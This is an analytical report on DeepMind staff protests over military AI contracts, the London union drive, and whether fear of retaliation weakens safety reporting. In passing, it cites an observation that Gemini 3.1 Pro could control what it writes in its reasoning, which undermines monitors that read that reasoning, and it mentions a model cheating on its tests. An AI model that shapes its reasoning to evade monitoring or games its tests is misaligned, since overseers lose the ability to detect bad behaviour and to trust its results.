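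New information can also turn policy dissent into a report of possible misconduct. In October 2025, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on leaked documents about Nimbus. According to the documents, Google and Amazon had agreed to alert Israel with a secret code if a court or investigator outside Israel obtained Israeli data and ordered the companies to keep quiet. Both companies have denied evading their legal obligations. An employee who knew of such an arrangement and believed it unlawful could have reported it to the Helpline, protected by the retaliation ban. There would still have been no official channel for Liguori's broader objection to working for Israel's military.

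Liguori stayed for several more months because, she told Breese, she saw value in fighting from the inside. By the time she resigned in October 2026, she was no longer trying to persuade managers. She sent DeepMind and her colleagues a letter urging them to "stay human", and Biddle reports that it circulated internally.

### The petition to Jeff Dean

Turner explains in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that he had little faith in petitions, partly because Google had already ignored a large one against its sales to US immigration agencies, the first target of his campaign. On 9 February 2026 he instead contacted Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, who suggested emailing Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Turner emailed all three, and none replied.

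Chief executives of very large companies can't answer every employee, and Turner was one of hundreds of research scientists at DeepMind. But he had followed the advice of Dean, one of the most senior people at the company. If that approach failed, employees without such advice had little reason to expect a better result.

Later that month, while the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept any lawful use, Turner and a few friends organised a petition asking Dean to "do everything in your power" to stop a deal that crossed their red lines on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Turner writes in his essay that about 250 people from DeepMind and Google Research signed. The organisers had told people not to share the text outside the company, but the New York Times obtained it.

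The petition asked only for Americans to be protected from warrantless surveillance. According to a footnote that the Times quoted, many signatories opposed such surveillance anywhere in the world, but the organisers limited the petition to Americans "to increase the probability of achieving our request". Turner now regrets this and thinks they gave away part of what they wanted before negotiations began.

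Some accounts mention a separate letter signed by more than 100 DeepMind employees. No reliable report confirms its existence, and the figure may be an early count of signatures on the petition to Dean.

Dean responded more than any other executive. In March, after Turner approached him, he signed the court brief supporting Anthropic. On 17 March the two had lunch in Mountain View, where Turner proposed that Dean lead a new body to review military contracts. Dean did not take up the idea. Turner keeps the rest of the conversation private.

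The brief may have had more effect than the petition. The New York Times reported on 18 March that the Google signatures had added to some officials' doubts about relying on the company, because they reminded them of the protests that had ended Project Maven. Turner had recruited eight of the 18 DeepMind signatories, so he may have helped slow the negotiations. But the brief was a public court document, and it had this effect by making the customer nervous. Turner had also sent several memos asking Google's lawyers to file a brief in the company's name. Google did not file one, though Microsoft did.

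Turner would expect a resignation threat from someone as valuable as Dean to have produced at least some binding limits, so he infers from the final contract that Dean never made one. This inference is weaker than Turner suggests, because when he answers objections at the end of the essay, he accepts that the Pentagon would have refused the limits he proposed. If so, the contract might have looked the same however hard Dean fought.

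Turner argues more convincingly that Google could have walked away, and that a threat from Dean might have persuaded it to. Google's decision to sign is some evidence that Dean made no such threat. But Pichai could have heard the threat and decided that defying the government would be worse than losing his chief scientist. Dean is not known to have given his own account.

### What managers told Turner before the signing

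According to Turner, senior managers told him throughout March not to worry, because the company's leaders cared about the same issues and would not sign an agreement allowing all lawful uses. Turner disagreed and circulated a heavily sourced memo on why he expected Google to give in. He pointed to its large government business, its exposure to antitrust cases and its record of complying with the authorities when less was at stake, such as when it voluntarily gave immigration officials a student protester's information. As far as he could tell, he persuaded none of the senior employees he showed the memo to.

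Turner turned out to be right within weeks. The managers may have believed what they told him. They may not have known about the negotiations, or the company may have changed its mind in April. Turner paraphrases them and gives no names, so readers can't tell how firm the assurances were. If his paraphrase is fair, though, the conversations did some harm, because an employee who believed Google would refuse had no reason to object in March, when the terms were still under negotiation.

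### The proposal that went unanswered

Turner did not want to oppose a deal without offering an alternative. He drafted 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules, which he called the Framework, and asked experts in military and surveillance law for comments. One called it "actually pretty good" and suggested improvements.

The Framework set two standards for government customers with coercive powers. Google's AI could not be part of a system that selects and attacks targets unless a human had appropriate control over each attack, and customers could not use it to turn bulk data into intelligence on people not already under investigation. The terms allowed logistics, research and defences against incoming munitions. A neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would check compliance. If a customer insisted on "all lawful use", Google would ask to see the legal memoranda behind each use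 and could decline any use that failed its standards.

Turner also proposed a review body of seven senior staff, appointed by the chief scientist, with two seats for Google Cloud. It could delay a contract by up to ten days but otherwise could only advise. If executives overruled it, the company would have to disclose this in a yearly report to all its AI employees. The proposal would have created an official place to hear objections to lawful contracts and a record of what happened to them, both of which Google lacked.

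Turner spent a week trying to get the Framework to Hassabis through management, then messaged him directly on 1 April. Hassabis replied that two senior DeepMind policy staff should evaluate it. Turner sent it to them and heard nothing. When he reminded them a few days later, one referred him to more junior colleagues. He met them about a week after that, and they seemed enthusiastic but told him not to expect an answer for months.

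Turner went back to the two senior people. One asked him to return with updates. Turner replied that the Pentagon's deadline for accepting its terms was 8 July, offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions, and asked them at least to decide whether Hassabis should look at the proposal again. They did not answer. Google signed the contract on 27 April, and Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11.45 that night.

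Turner's two published accounts differ slightly on how much attention the proposal received. In the long essay, he writes that Hassabis's lieutenants never evaluated it. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, a shorter version for Transformer, he writes that relatively junior staff gave it an initial review and that the senior staff never got back to him. The shorter version fits the events better. It also reflects somewhat better on Google, since it means at least some policy staff read the proposal and discussed it with him.

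Turner allows that there may have been "some unknown but legitimate complication". For example, the policy staff may have been unable to discuss a live negotiation over classified work, or may have used parts of his proposal without telling him. Neither would have prevented them from sending a short acknowledgement. Turner never found out whether Hassabis received the evaluation he had asked for.

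Hassabis may also have disliked the idea itself. Years earlier he had tried to give DeepMind a semi-independent board, and Pichai had refused. In a passage from his biography that Turner quotes, Hassabis doubts that such a board would act well under real pressure. He had decided instead to earn the trust of Google's leaders so that he could take part in decisions when a safety issue arose. Turner answers that an individual insider faces the same pressure as a board, with less transparency and with shares and friendships to protect. He adds that Hassabis's approach produced no binding limits in the Pentagon contract.

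Turner's reply is persuasive about transparency, but his own design also relied heavily on one person. The chief scientist would choose the review body, and Turner had Dean in mind. On 5 August, less than five months after their lunch, Pichai announced in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Dean was leaving after 27 years. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that he was founding a start-up with three other senior colleagues. If Google had adopted the Framework, the body's future would have depended on a successor whom Pichai could help to choose. Staff would at least have learned from the yearly report if executives began to overrule the body.

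### The letter to Sundar Pichai

The largest protest came last, on 27 April, when more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that they came from DeepMind, Google Cloud and other divisions. The employees wrote that, as people working on AI, they knew these systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes".

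The February petition's signatories would have accepted military work within certain limits, whereas the April letter called on Google to reject all classified work. Turner thought this was the wrong place to draw the line, but he signed the letter because he preferred that line to none.

The letter had almost no time to influence Google's decision. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) appeared at 12.10 p.m. Washington time, and Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. the same day, according to Bloomberg's later report. The gap was less than four hours if the source meant Washington time, or less than seven if it was California time. Executives may have heard about the letter while employees were still collecting signatures, but they had presumably settled most of the terms by then.

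Miller reported that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, answered employees' concerns the following day. He gave staff the company's reasons, but only after the contract was in force. Turner recalls that managers commonly repeated what a spokesperson had told newspapers about industry-standard terms, so employees who had asked their managers learned little that they could not have read in the press.

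### Disagreement or a failed channel

Pichai could have considered the objections properly and still signed the deal. The 600 people who signed the April letter were about 0.3% of Alphabet's roughly 190,000 employees, and he also had to consider what the government had done to Anthropic.

A more useful test is whether someone with authority considered the objection before the decision and answered it honestly. On the available evidence, neither Liguori's request for a discussion nor the letter to Pichai met this test. The petition to Dean did, although Dean could not decide the matter alone. Turner's proposal is harder to judge. Hassabis replied promptly and junior staff engaged with it, but Turner never heard whether anyone with authority had considered it.

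Google's leaders may have understood the objections but decided that the danger of defying the Pentagon outweighed them. Employees had been raising these objections since 2018, and Hassabis had signed a pledge based on similar ones. This would explain why Google signed the contract, but not why managers told Turner that the company would refuse such terms, or why it left employees to discover the signing from the news. Those complaints would stand even if signing was the right decision.

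The evidence also overrepresents failed objections, because employees who fail may resign and write about it, while those who quietly persuade a manager have no reason to tell a journalist. When Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone-swarm competition in February 2026, it officially blamed a lack of "resourcing", but leaked records that Bloomberg reviewed linked the decision to an internal ethics review. Without the leak, staff who opposed the project would not have known that ethical concerns had played a part. It is not known whether employees' objections prompted the review, or whether an ordinary employee could request one.

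News outlets have confirmed parts of the objectors' accounts. The New York Times reported on the petition, Bloomberg received the April letter from its organisers, and openDemocracy saw what Liguori wrote to her team. Reports of the managers' assurances, the refused meeting and the unanswered messages come only from Turner and Liguori. Turner warns that readers can't verify his descriptions of private conversations and should weigh his claims accordingly. He also says he left out material that would have helped his case because he does not quote private remarks without permission. Google has responded with general statements about dialogue and its channels, and neither Hassabis nor the policy staff are known to have responded to Turner's account.

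If Turner and Liguori are broadly right, Google could easily have given them a better hearing. Without changing its decision, it could have replied to Turner in two sentences, offered Liguori another place to discuss Nimbus, and told staff about the contract on the day it signed.

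## The union campaign and the right to refuse work

Turner and Liguori raised most of their objections alone or with a few friends. By the spring of 2026, some of their colleagues in London were seeking union recognition. An employer that recognises a union agrees, or is ordered, to bargain with it over a group of workers. The campaigners hope to use recognition to influence Google's military work and to win an individual right to refuse it. By default, British law would give a recognised union much less than the campaigners want.

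### Why frightened employees might organise

A manager can deal with one engineer who criticises a contract alone, but if several hundred colleagues make the same demand, Google can't punish them all without damaging its own research. Acting as a group is still risky, since the company fired about 50 people after the 2024 protest, but a union adds legal protection for people who take part in its activities.

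A union can also supply a spokesperson who doesn't work for Google, so the company can't pass them over for promotion or use an employment contract to stop them criticising it. When the DeepMind campaign became public, for example, John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) urged staff to demand that their employer "stop circling the ethical drain of military-industrial contracts".

The organisers inside DeepMind have stayed anonymous. Two of them told Steinhorn that they took some inspiration from Serbia's "faceless" student movement, which has no public leader. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* promises that Google will not receive the details of anyone who signs. Anonymity makes it hard for managers to single anyone out, but it also makes it harder for undecided colleagues to see how much support the campaign has. A secret ballot helps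 with both problems because it counts supporters without identifying them.

### The campaign so far

In early May 2026 the CWU and a second union, Unite, wrote to Google asking it to recognise them jointly for DeepMind's UK staff. The CWU's members at DeepMind, who belong to its United Tech and Allied Workers branch, had voted 98% in favour. Nolan (2026) points out in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that only CWU members voted. Turnout and membership figures are not public, so the 98% could represent several hundred people or a few dozen.

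The bid covered at least 1,000 people attached to the London office, and more recent reports put the number at 1,200. The letter gave Google 10 working days to recognise the unions or take another step, such as agreeing to mediated talks. On 19 May Google rejected voluntary recognition but offered to continue discussions through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson describing the rejected request as one to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday".

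The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) concerns the two unions' earlier application for recognition at Google UK Limited. Google still had no recognised union in the UK in May 2026, so that application had not succeeded.

On 1 December 2026 Steinhorn reported that DeepMind's London staff would vote soon, but gave no date. Employees told her that management first argued that unions were undemocratic and later made legal arguments about what a union could negotiate. They also described managers as "timid" since Liguori's interviews. According to Steinhorn, Google is now looking to amend the ban on criticism in existing contracts, a change staff had requested in November. She credits this to Liguori's public campaigning, but Liguori had also worked on the union drive before she resigned, so the effects of the two efforts are hard to separate.

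*Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that a third union, Prospect, made an agreement with Google in November that lets the union recruit in buildings such as King's Cross. The agreement follows from a new legal right of access but doesn't oblige Google to bargain with Prospect.

### How recognition works

An employer can agree to recognise a union at any time, and the two sides can then negotiate about whatever they like. If an employer with at least 21 workers refuses, the union can use a statutory procedure. According to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), Google's offer gave the two sides 20 working days for talks, which they could extend. If the talks fail, the unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), an independent public body that can order recognition.

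The CAC first decides whether to accept the application. Normally, at least 10% of the proposed bargaining unit, the group the union wants to negotiate for, must be union members, which means 120 people in a unit of 1,200. The Employment Rights Act 2025 removed the requirement to show that a majority would probably favour recognition. Unions that apply jointly must also be able to work together. The Central Arbitration Committee's form, *CAC Part 1 Employer Response* (2026), invites employers to give reasons if they think the unions will not co-operate.

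The parties then have to agree on the bargaining unit, or the CAC decides it for them. This can cause long arguments in a workplace where many senior people also manage others. The CWU's tech branch is in such a dispute over UK staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) reports that the two sides could not agree on managers' place in the unit, so the CAC scheduled a hearing for 29 October. The same question could arise over DeepMind's research leads.

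If most people in the unit already belong to the union, the CAC can order recognition without a ballot. Otherwise it usually holds one. Before the 2025 Act, the union needed a majority of the votes and the support of at least 40% of the unit, which at DeepMind would have meant 480 people. Now it needs only the majority. The organisers hope that more than half of the office will vote. If 600 people voted, 301 votes in favour would be enough.

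The time a recognition application takes varies a good deal. A rail workers' union applied for recognition at Premier Rail Services on 22 April 2026 and obtained it on 3 September, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026). The CWU applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025, and more than a year later a separate *Recognition Decision* (2026) from the committee declared that the union was not entitled to it. *CAC Expanded to Support Employment Rights Act Changes* (2026), a government press release, announced 23 new committee members from July.

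### What the campaigners want

Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists the main demands. The campaigners want Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI, restore the pledge against weapons and surveillance that it withdrew in 2025, and create an independent ethics oversight body. They also want individuals to have the right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds. *AI Workers Against the War Machine* (2026), an essay by a DeepMind employee, also lists a demand for assurances about redundancies caused by automation.

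The first demand would rule out translation and fleet maintenance for the Pentagon as well as targeting. This goes much further than the February petition to Jeff Dean, which accepted military work within limits. One DeepMind employee told Computer Weekly that even administrative uses were making what the employee called Israel's genocide of Palestinians "cheaper, faster and more efficient". Limiting a contract to peaceful tasks would not meet that objection.

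Restoring the pledge would be a smaller step, since the old AI Principles did not forbid all military work. But Google deleted the pledge once and could do so again. An agreement that required the union's consent to any change would be more durable than another public pledge. The demand for an oversight body leaves the most to negotiate, including who would appoint its members and whether they could see classified contracts or stop them.

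A recognised union could also press for better whistleblower protection. Google's ban on retaliation doesn't clearly cover policy dissent, and a few added words could extend it to employees who object to a lawful contract. Google could agree to this without losing any military business, so it may be one of the easier demands to win.

### Testing the right to refuse

A right to refuse work on moral grounds would let an employee decline a task she thinks seriously wrong without losing pay, rank or her job, but not stop Google from doing the work. For the right to offer much protection, a written agreement would have to specify what counts as contributing to a project and who decides whether an objection is genuine.

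Suppose Google asks a researcher to write software that picks out possible targets in drone footage. This is the easiest case for a right to refuse, because her work would have a direct and foreseeable use in killing people. She would decline, and Google would give her other work. It could then assign the software to a colleague who doesn't object. She wouldn't have to act against her conscience, but her refusal would make no difference to the people in the footage unless so many researchers refused that Google struggled to staff the project.

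The case becomes harder if the software already exists and she is best able to stop it from mistaking ambulances for military trucks. She may feel that repairing a weapon is as wrong as building it, yet her refusal could get civilians killed. Britain's Abortion Act 1967 deals with a similar conflict. It lets medical staff refuse to take part in a termination unless treatment is necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury to her. An agreement at Google could include an exception for urgent safety repairs, though some objectors would find it unacceptable.

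A researcher who improves Gemini's general reasoning is in a different position. Hospitals, schools and the Pentagon may all benefit from the same improvement. If she can refuse because one customer is a military, almost everyone who works on Gemini can refuse almost everything they do and still expect to be paid. Google would not agree to that. But if the right excludes general work, it doesn't cover most of what DeepMind contributes to the military, because the Pentagon is buying access to general-purpose models.

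The Supreme Court drew a line of this kind in *Greater Glasgow Health Board v Doogan* (2014). Two midwives who coordinated a labour ward argued that the Abortion Act also let them refuse to supervise and support colleagues involved in terminations. The court held that the right covered only hands-on participation. Under the same approach, the targeting researcher could refuse but the Gemini researcher could not.

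Under a somewhat broader test, staff could refuse any work that Google would not have wanted done if it had no military customers. An engineer told to loosen a safety filter at the Pentagon's request could refuse, even though she would not be working on a weapon. An engineer making Gemini smaller and faster could not refuse, since ordinary customers want that too. Yet the DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune in May thought that size and speed were the current obstacles to using such models in drones. The test also works only if the engineer knows why someone wants the work, which she may not on a classified project.

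According to Steinhorn, the organisers want staff to be able to stop working on anything that "may enable" a government to carry out surveillance or kill civilians indiscriminately. That wording could easily cover a general-purpose model. The organisers will probably have to choose between a narrow right that Google might grant and a broad one that would cover most of the work they object to.

The right could also expose the people it is meant to help, because an employee using it would have to tell a manager that she objects to military work, which frightened staff have been avoiding. Google could reduce this risk by staffing such projects only with volunteers, so that nobody had to explain a refusal. But the projects would then have fewer sceptics, who may be the people most likely to notice problems.

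### The research strike

The wider campaign has also raised the possibility of a "research strike". Computer Weekly describes this as staff abstaining from work that they expect to significantly improve core products, such as the Gemini assistant. Strikers would still come to work, and might answer email and fix faults while declining to develop a better training method. DeepMind staff around the world were considering the idea in May, but no such strike was known to have taken place by early December.

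The tactic suits a research laboratory because Google is competing to release better models, and a few months without new ideas could set it back more than a one-day walkout. It is also hard to detect, because experiments often fail and a manager can't easily tell a striker from a researcher having a bad quarter. That protects frightened employees, but Google can't respond to pressure it doesn't notice. To bargain with the strike, staff would have to announce it and show that enough people were taking part, which would reduce that protection.

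Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes" because their systems need continuous maintenance, though she added that staff were not close to striking. Her argument supports a full strike better than a research strike, because a research strike as Computer Weekly describes it would let much of the maintenance continue.

Strikers could also lose money. In *Wiluszynski v Tower Hamlets* (1989), a council employee did most of his job but joined a union boycott of councillors' enquiries. The council had warned that it would not pay for partial work, and the Court of Appeal held that it owed him nothing for the period of the boycott. Google might try to deny pay to researchers who withheld only their best ideas, if it could identify them.

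British employees dismissed for striking without their union's backing generally can't claim unfair dismissal. A union can lawfully call a strike only after a ballot, and only over a trade dispute, which must mainly concern matters such as working conditions, dismissals or the allocation of work. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), a broadcasting union threatened to block transmission of the FA Cup Final to South Africa in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute, but Lord Denning suggested that it might have become one if the union had asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts.

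A strike to make Google stop working for the Pentagon would look much like the South African protest. A strike for a right to refuse military assignments would be easier to defend, because it would concern what Google can require of its own staff. The unions could not rely on this completely, because Lord Cross warned in *Universe Tankships v International Transport Workers' Federation* (1982) that a union can't turn an unrelated dispute into one about working conditions just by demanding a contract term. Staff in the United States would take a greater risk, since American labour law generally doesn't protect people who stay on the job but refuse part of their work.

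### Kirsch's case for recognition

Andreas Kirsch, the research scientist who resigned in October, argued in his essay *Trust is not Governance* that union recognition is the most realistic route to oversight of Google's military work. With that title, he rejected the trust in leaders that, according to Liguori, the company had encouraged. His claim depends partly on how badly the alternatives have done, and petitions, Turner's proposal and Hassabis's place among Google's leaders had produced no known binding limits.

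Recognition would give staff a permanent organisation that Google would legally have to deal with on at least some subjects. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff might win "a seat at the table" in ethics reviews, in decisions about deployment or even on Alphabet's board. Kirsch and Turner doubt the value of such a seat when a company leader holds it. But union members could replace a representative who stopped pressing their case.

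But recognition alone would not give the union oversight. Under the statutory procedure, Google would have to bargain only about pay, hours and holidays. It would also have to give the union information needed for that bargaining, but this duty has a national security exception, so it would be of little use for inspecting a classified contract. According to Steinhorn, management already argues that employees can't negotiate over which contracts and technologies they work on. The law can't force Google to discuss those subjects, but Google could agree to. The unions' petition asked for bargaining on pay, hours and holidays, so they evidently knew they couldn't compel more.

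A union with bargaining rights over pay might still gain influence over military work, for example if well-paid researchers accepted a smaller rise in return for a right to refuse it. How much Google would offer depends on how badly it needs those researchers. Employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and that its human resources team worries about people leaving. The researcher who spoke to Nolan thought staff had never had much direct power, and that protests worked by "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough".

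Google may be able to tolerate that. It lost several of its best-known AI researchers in 2026 and kept the contract. DeepMind also has about a dozen offices across North America and Europe, so Google could move military work away from a unionised London office. Automation may also weaken the researchers' position. Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its peak* argues that staff at AI companies won't have this much power for long, and organisers in London told Steinhorn that they wanted a union before employers could call researchers replaceable. This is a good reason to organise quickly, but it also means Google may gain by delaying.

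Many colleagues may also support the Pentagon contract, or at least not mind it. The 98% vote came from people who had already joined a union, many presumably because of military work. The coming ballot will be a much better test of opinion in the London office, but only on whether staff want a union. An engineer could vote yes because she fears redundancy and still think Google was right to sign the contract.

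## What the fear implies for safety and ethics at the lab

The coming ballot will count how many of DeepMind's London staff want a union, but not how many would speak up about a dangerous flaw in Gemini, which matters to far more people. If the fear of criticising the Pentagon contract also stops engineers from reporting technical problems, the laboratory is less safe than it looks. There is good evidence that the fear exists, but much less that it stops engineers from reporting such problems.

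### Safety culture and psychological safety

An organisation's safety culture is the set of shared habits that determine whether people report dangers and whether anyone acts on the reports. The British psychologist James Reason gave an influential account of it in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). He argued that managers can prevent accidents only if they know what is going wrong, and that they learn much of this from their staff, so they need a reporting culture, in which people are willing to report errors and near misses, including their own. People will do so only in what Reason called a just culture, where they trust the organisation to treat them fairly. A just culture still punishes recklessness, but everyone knows which behaviour is acceptable and which is not.

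Reason also compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* uses the same image for the safeguards on robots that run Gemini, and says that "No single slice is a perfect barrier". Employees who report what they notice would be another layer of defence.

Psychological safety, a narrower idea, is a team's shared belief that its members can safely take risks with each other, such as admitting a mistake or challenging a colleague. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School defined it this way in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999). Her questionnaire includes items on whether the team holds mistakes against people and whether members can bring up tough issues. Because the belief is shared within a team, it can vary widely between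 teams at one company.

In a 1996 study of eight hospital nursing units, Edmondson found more recorded medication errors in the best-led units, where she had expected the fewest. Recorded rates differed about tenfold between units. She concluded that nurses in the well-led units were more willing to report errors. If DeepMind's managers receive few safety reports, they can't tell from the number alone whether the laboratory is safe or its staff are afraid to report problems.

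### Research on why people stay silent

Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003) and found that 85% had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. When asked why, 30% said they feared being seen as troublemakers or otherwise thought badly of, 25% thought speaking up would achieve nothing, and 22.5% feared punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion. The sample was small, and the 85% includes people who had felt this way only once. But if DeepMind's staff have similar reasons, a believable promise never to punish critics would remove only some of their reasons for staying silent.

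*Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (2014) is a randomised trial of whether a manager's behaviour causes silence, which interviews can't establish. Barzallo Salazar and colleagues assigned 55 medical students to work with a senior surgeon who either encouraged or discouraged questions, and later confronted the students with a deliberate surgical error. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students spoke up (82%), compared with 8 of 27 (30%) in the discouraged group.

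The surgeon's manner was enough to change whether most students mentioned an error, though medical students are more junior than most research engineers and the setting was artificial. A DeepMind manager who refuses to discuss a subject, as one did with Sofia Liguori, could similarly silence other people on the team without retaliating against anyone.

### The argument that fear makes the laboratory less safe

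Critics of Google seldom set out the argument in full, but it has roughly this form:

1. Staff know of dangers that outsiders cannot see.
2. Fear keeps some of them silent.
3. Internal channels do not make up for their silence.
4. The laboratory therefore loses a check on dangerous decisions.

Most of the evidence of fear concerns criticism of military contracts or of Google in public, but the most serious dangers may be technical faults that an engineer would normally report to a colleague. The conclusion holds for technical safety only if staff who stay silent about the contracts or the company also stay silent about technical faults.

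### What staff know that outsiders don't

Outsiders can learn a lot about AI models without a whistleblower. The contents of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) list independent external testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for cybersecurity and for harmful manipulation. Researchers can also test a model after its release. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, writes that the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. That could matter for safety, because researchers read a model's reasoning to look for bad behaviour.

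But Cheng adds that nobody knew this when the model came out, because the relevant test did not yet exist. Outside testers usually work on a finished or nearly finished model, for as long as the company allows. Staff see failed training runs, abandoned experiments and customers' requests, so they may notice a problem months earlier.

Staff have less of an advantage over outsiders in knowing how the military uses Gemini. If Alex Turner is right that Google can't see the requests its models handle on classified networks, the engineers who built Gemini can't see them either. They know how often the model makes mistakes, but not what the Pentagon asks it to do. So their inside knowledge is greatest on technical faults, while the best evidence that they fear retaliation concerns military contracts.

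### How much silence fear causes

The October and November interviews indicate that some DeepMind staff were afraid to speak. An optimist could reply that a laboratory can tolerate quite a lot of fear if enough people know about each danger, because only one of them needs to report it. If ten engineers know about a fault and each has a 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 11% (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

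This objection is good for faults that many people can see, but weaker for a fault that only two specialists understand, because the chance that both stay silent rises to 64% (0.8² = 0.64). The calculation also assumes that the engineers decide independently. If all ten remember the same dismissal, or each expects someone else to report the fault, they may all stay quiet. And a manager may find it easy to disregard a single warning, particularly shortly before a release.

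It is unclear whether this fear makes DeepMind staff less likely to report technical problems. Someone who wants to avoid the press may still speak frankly in a meeting. Google could measure the difference with an anonymous survey that has separate questions about military contracts, public criticism and faults in models.

### Whether internal channels make up for it

Google's best reply is that staff don't have to go to the press because they can report dangers internally. DeepMind's reporting policy covers credible safety concerns, and outside assessors rate it about as highly as the policies of DeepMind's main competitors.

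The Future of Life Institute assessed nine AI companies for its July 2026 index and scored their whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 criteria. It took most of the criteria from international standards, including the EU's whistleblowing directive, and added some on AI. The four best-rated companies scored as follows.

| Group of criteria | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
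| Reporting channels, access and coverage | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Protection against retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Investigations | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Checks on how well the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Provisions on AI safety | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 |

No other company scored above 1.0. Google did best of the four on protection against retaliation, partly because it got 10 out of 10 for promising to protect staff who go to the media as a last resort. Anthropic got 0 for that, but it got 10 for letting a person making a report and the investigators contact each other anonymously, where Google got 0.

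One of Google's scores now looks doubtful. The Institute gave the company 9 out of 10 for stating that non-disparagement agreements can't block safety-related whistleblowing, but it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, five months before the lifetime ban on criticism became widely known. The score could still be right, since the policy may override the ban, but staff who can't easily find the policy may not know that.

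Even cutting that 9 to 0 would barely affect the ranking, because the overall score is the average of the five groups. Google's total would fall only to about 5.4, level with OpenAI. A company can therefore do fairly well in this comparison and still use a contract to silence critics, as Meta does. An arbitration ruling forbids its former policy director Sarah Wynn-Williams from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. The Institute considers Meta's policy score reasonable but undermined by this enforcement.

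The index also covers conduct but does not score it numerically. By its standards for a good reporting culture, at least 70% of staff should agree in an anonymous survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The company should also have had no credible case of retaliation in the past two years, and should publicly promise not to enforce old secrecy agreements on safety topics. Google is not known to have published such a survey, and the dismissed DeepMind engineer's tribunal claim falls within the two years. A panel of seven experts gave Google DeepMind a C- for governance and accountability overall, compared with a B for Anthropic and a C for OpenAI.

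AIWI rates only how open companies are about their whistleblowing policies. It points out that a published policy may be ineffective, but that outsiders can't judge a policy they haven't seen. When AIWI launched its campaign in 2025, *Call on AI companies* reported that five of the six companies it looked at had not published their policies. Anthropic has since done so, and OpenAI's policy is also public. Google answered in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) that its code of conduct is public and that it also has "several internal policies". The Institute still found no public policy from DeepMind in its July 2026 index.

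Formal channels may do less than companies hope. James Detert and Amy Edmondson interviewed nearly 200 people at a large technology company for *Why Employees Are Afraid to Speak* (2007). The company had an ombudsperson and grievance procedures, yet about half of them felt it was not safe to speak up. Their fears often came from stories about colleagues who had supposedly lost their jobs after saying the wrong thing.

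An engineer can also raise a concern through a reporting channel, be turned down, and then hold back a stronger warning. During the last flight of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, the NASA engineer Rodney Rocha asked for images of possible damage to the wing, and managers decided not to get them. He drafted an email calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it. He told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. The damage destroyed the shuttle on its return and killed seven astronauts. It is uncertain whether the images would have saved them.

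So internal channels probably make up for some of the silence. They work best for engineers who know the policy exists and expect someone to act on their reports, but DeepMind has published little that would let outsiders judge how many of its engineers meet both conditions.

### From military contracts to technical safety

There are good reasons to doubt that staff who keep quiet about the Pentagon will also keep quiet about faulty models. Finding faults is part of many researchers' jobs, and their colleagues usually welcome it. A researcher can report that a model cheats on its tests without accusing an executive of breaking a promise or taking a side in a war. The known dismissals over military work all followed protests about Israel. Psychological safety also varies between teams, so a researcher could routinely criticise a colleague's experiments but never mention the Pentagon.

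Technical criticism and objections to military work can overlap. Suppose an engineer finds that Gemini often mistakes ambulances for military trucks. That is a technical fault and also an argument against one military use of the model. If colleagues have got into trouble for opposing military work, she may worry that her manager will take her report as a protest. She could leave out the military example, but then the report wouldn't show why the fault is urgent.

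The fear can also harm technical safety by driving people out. Turner was an alignment researcher who worked on making AI systems do what people intend, and Google lost his work because of a dispute about a contract. If the employees most willing to challenge their managers leave over military work, fewer will remain to question a risky release. However, four public resignations are too few to establish such a pattern.

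The anonymous employees in Wilkins complained that the ban on criticism stopped them from telling the public about the harms of AI in general. This is the most direct evidence that the fear extends beyond military contracts, but nobody in that article described withholding a technical report from a manager.

### The move of the responsibility team

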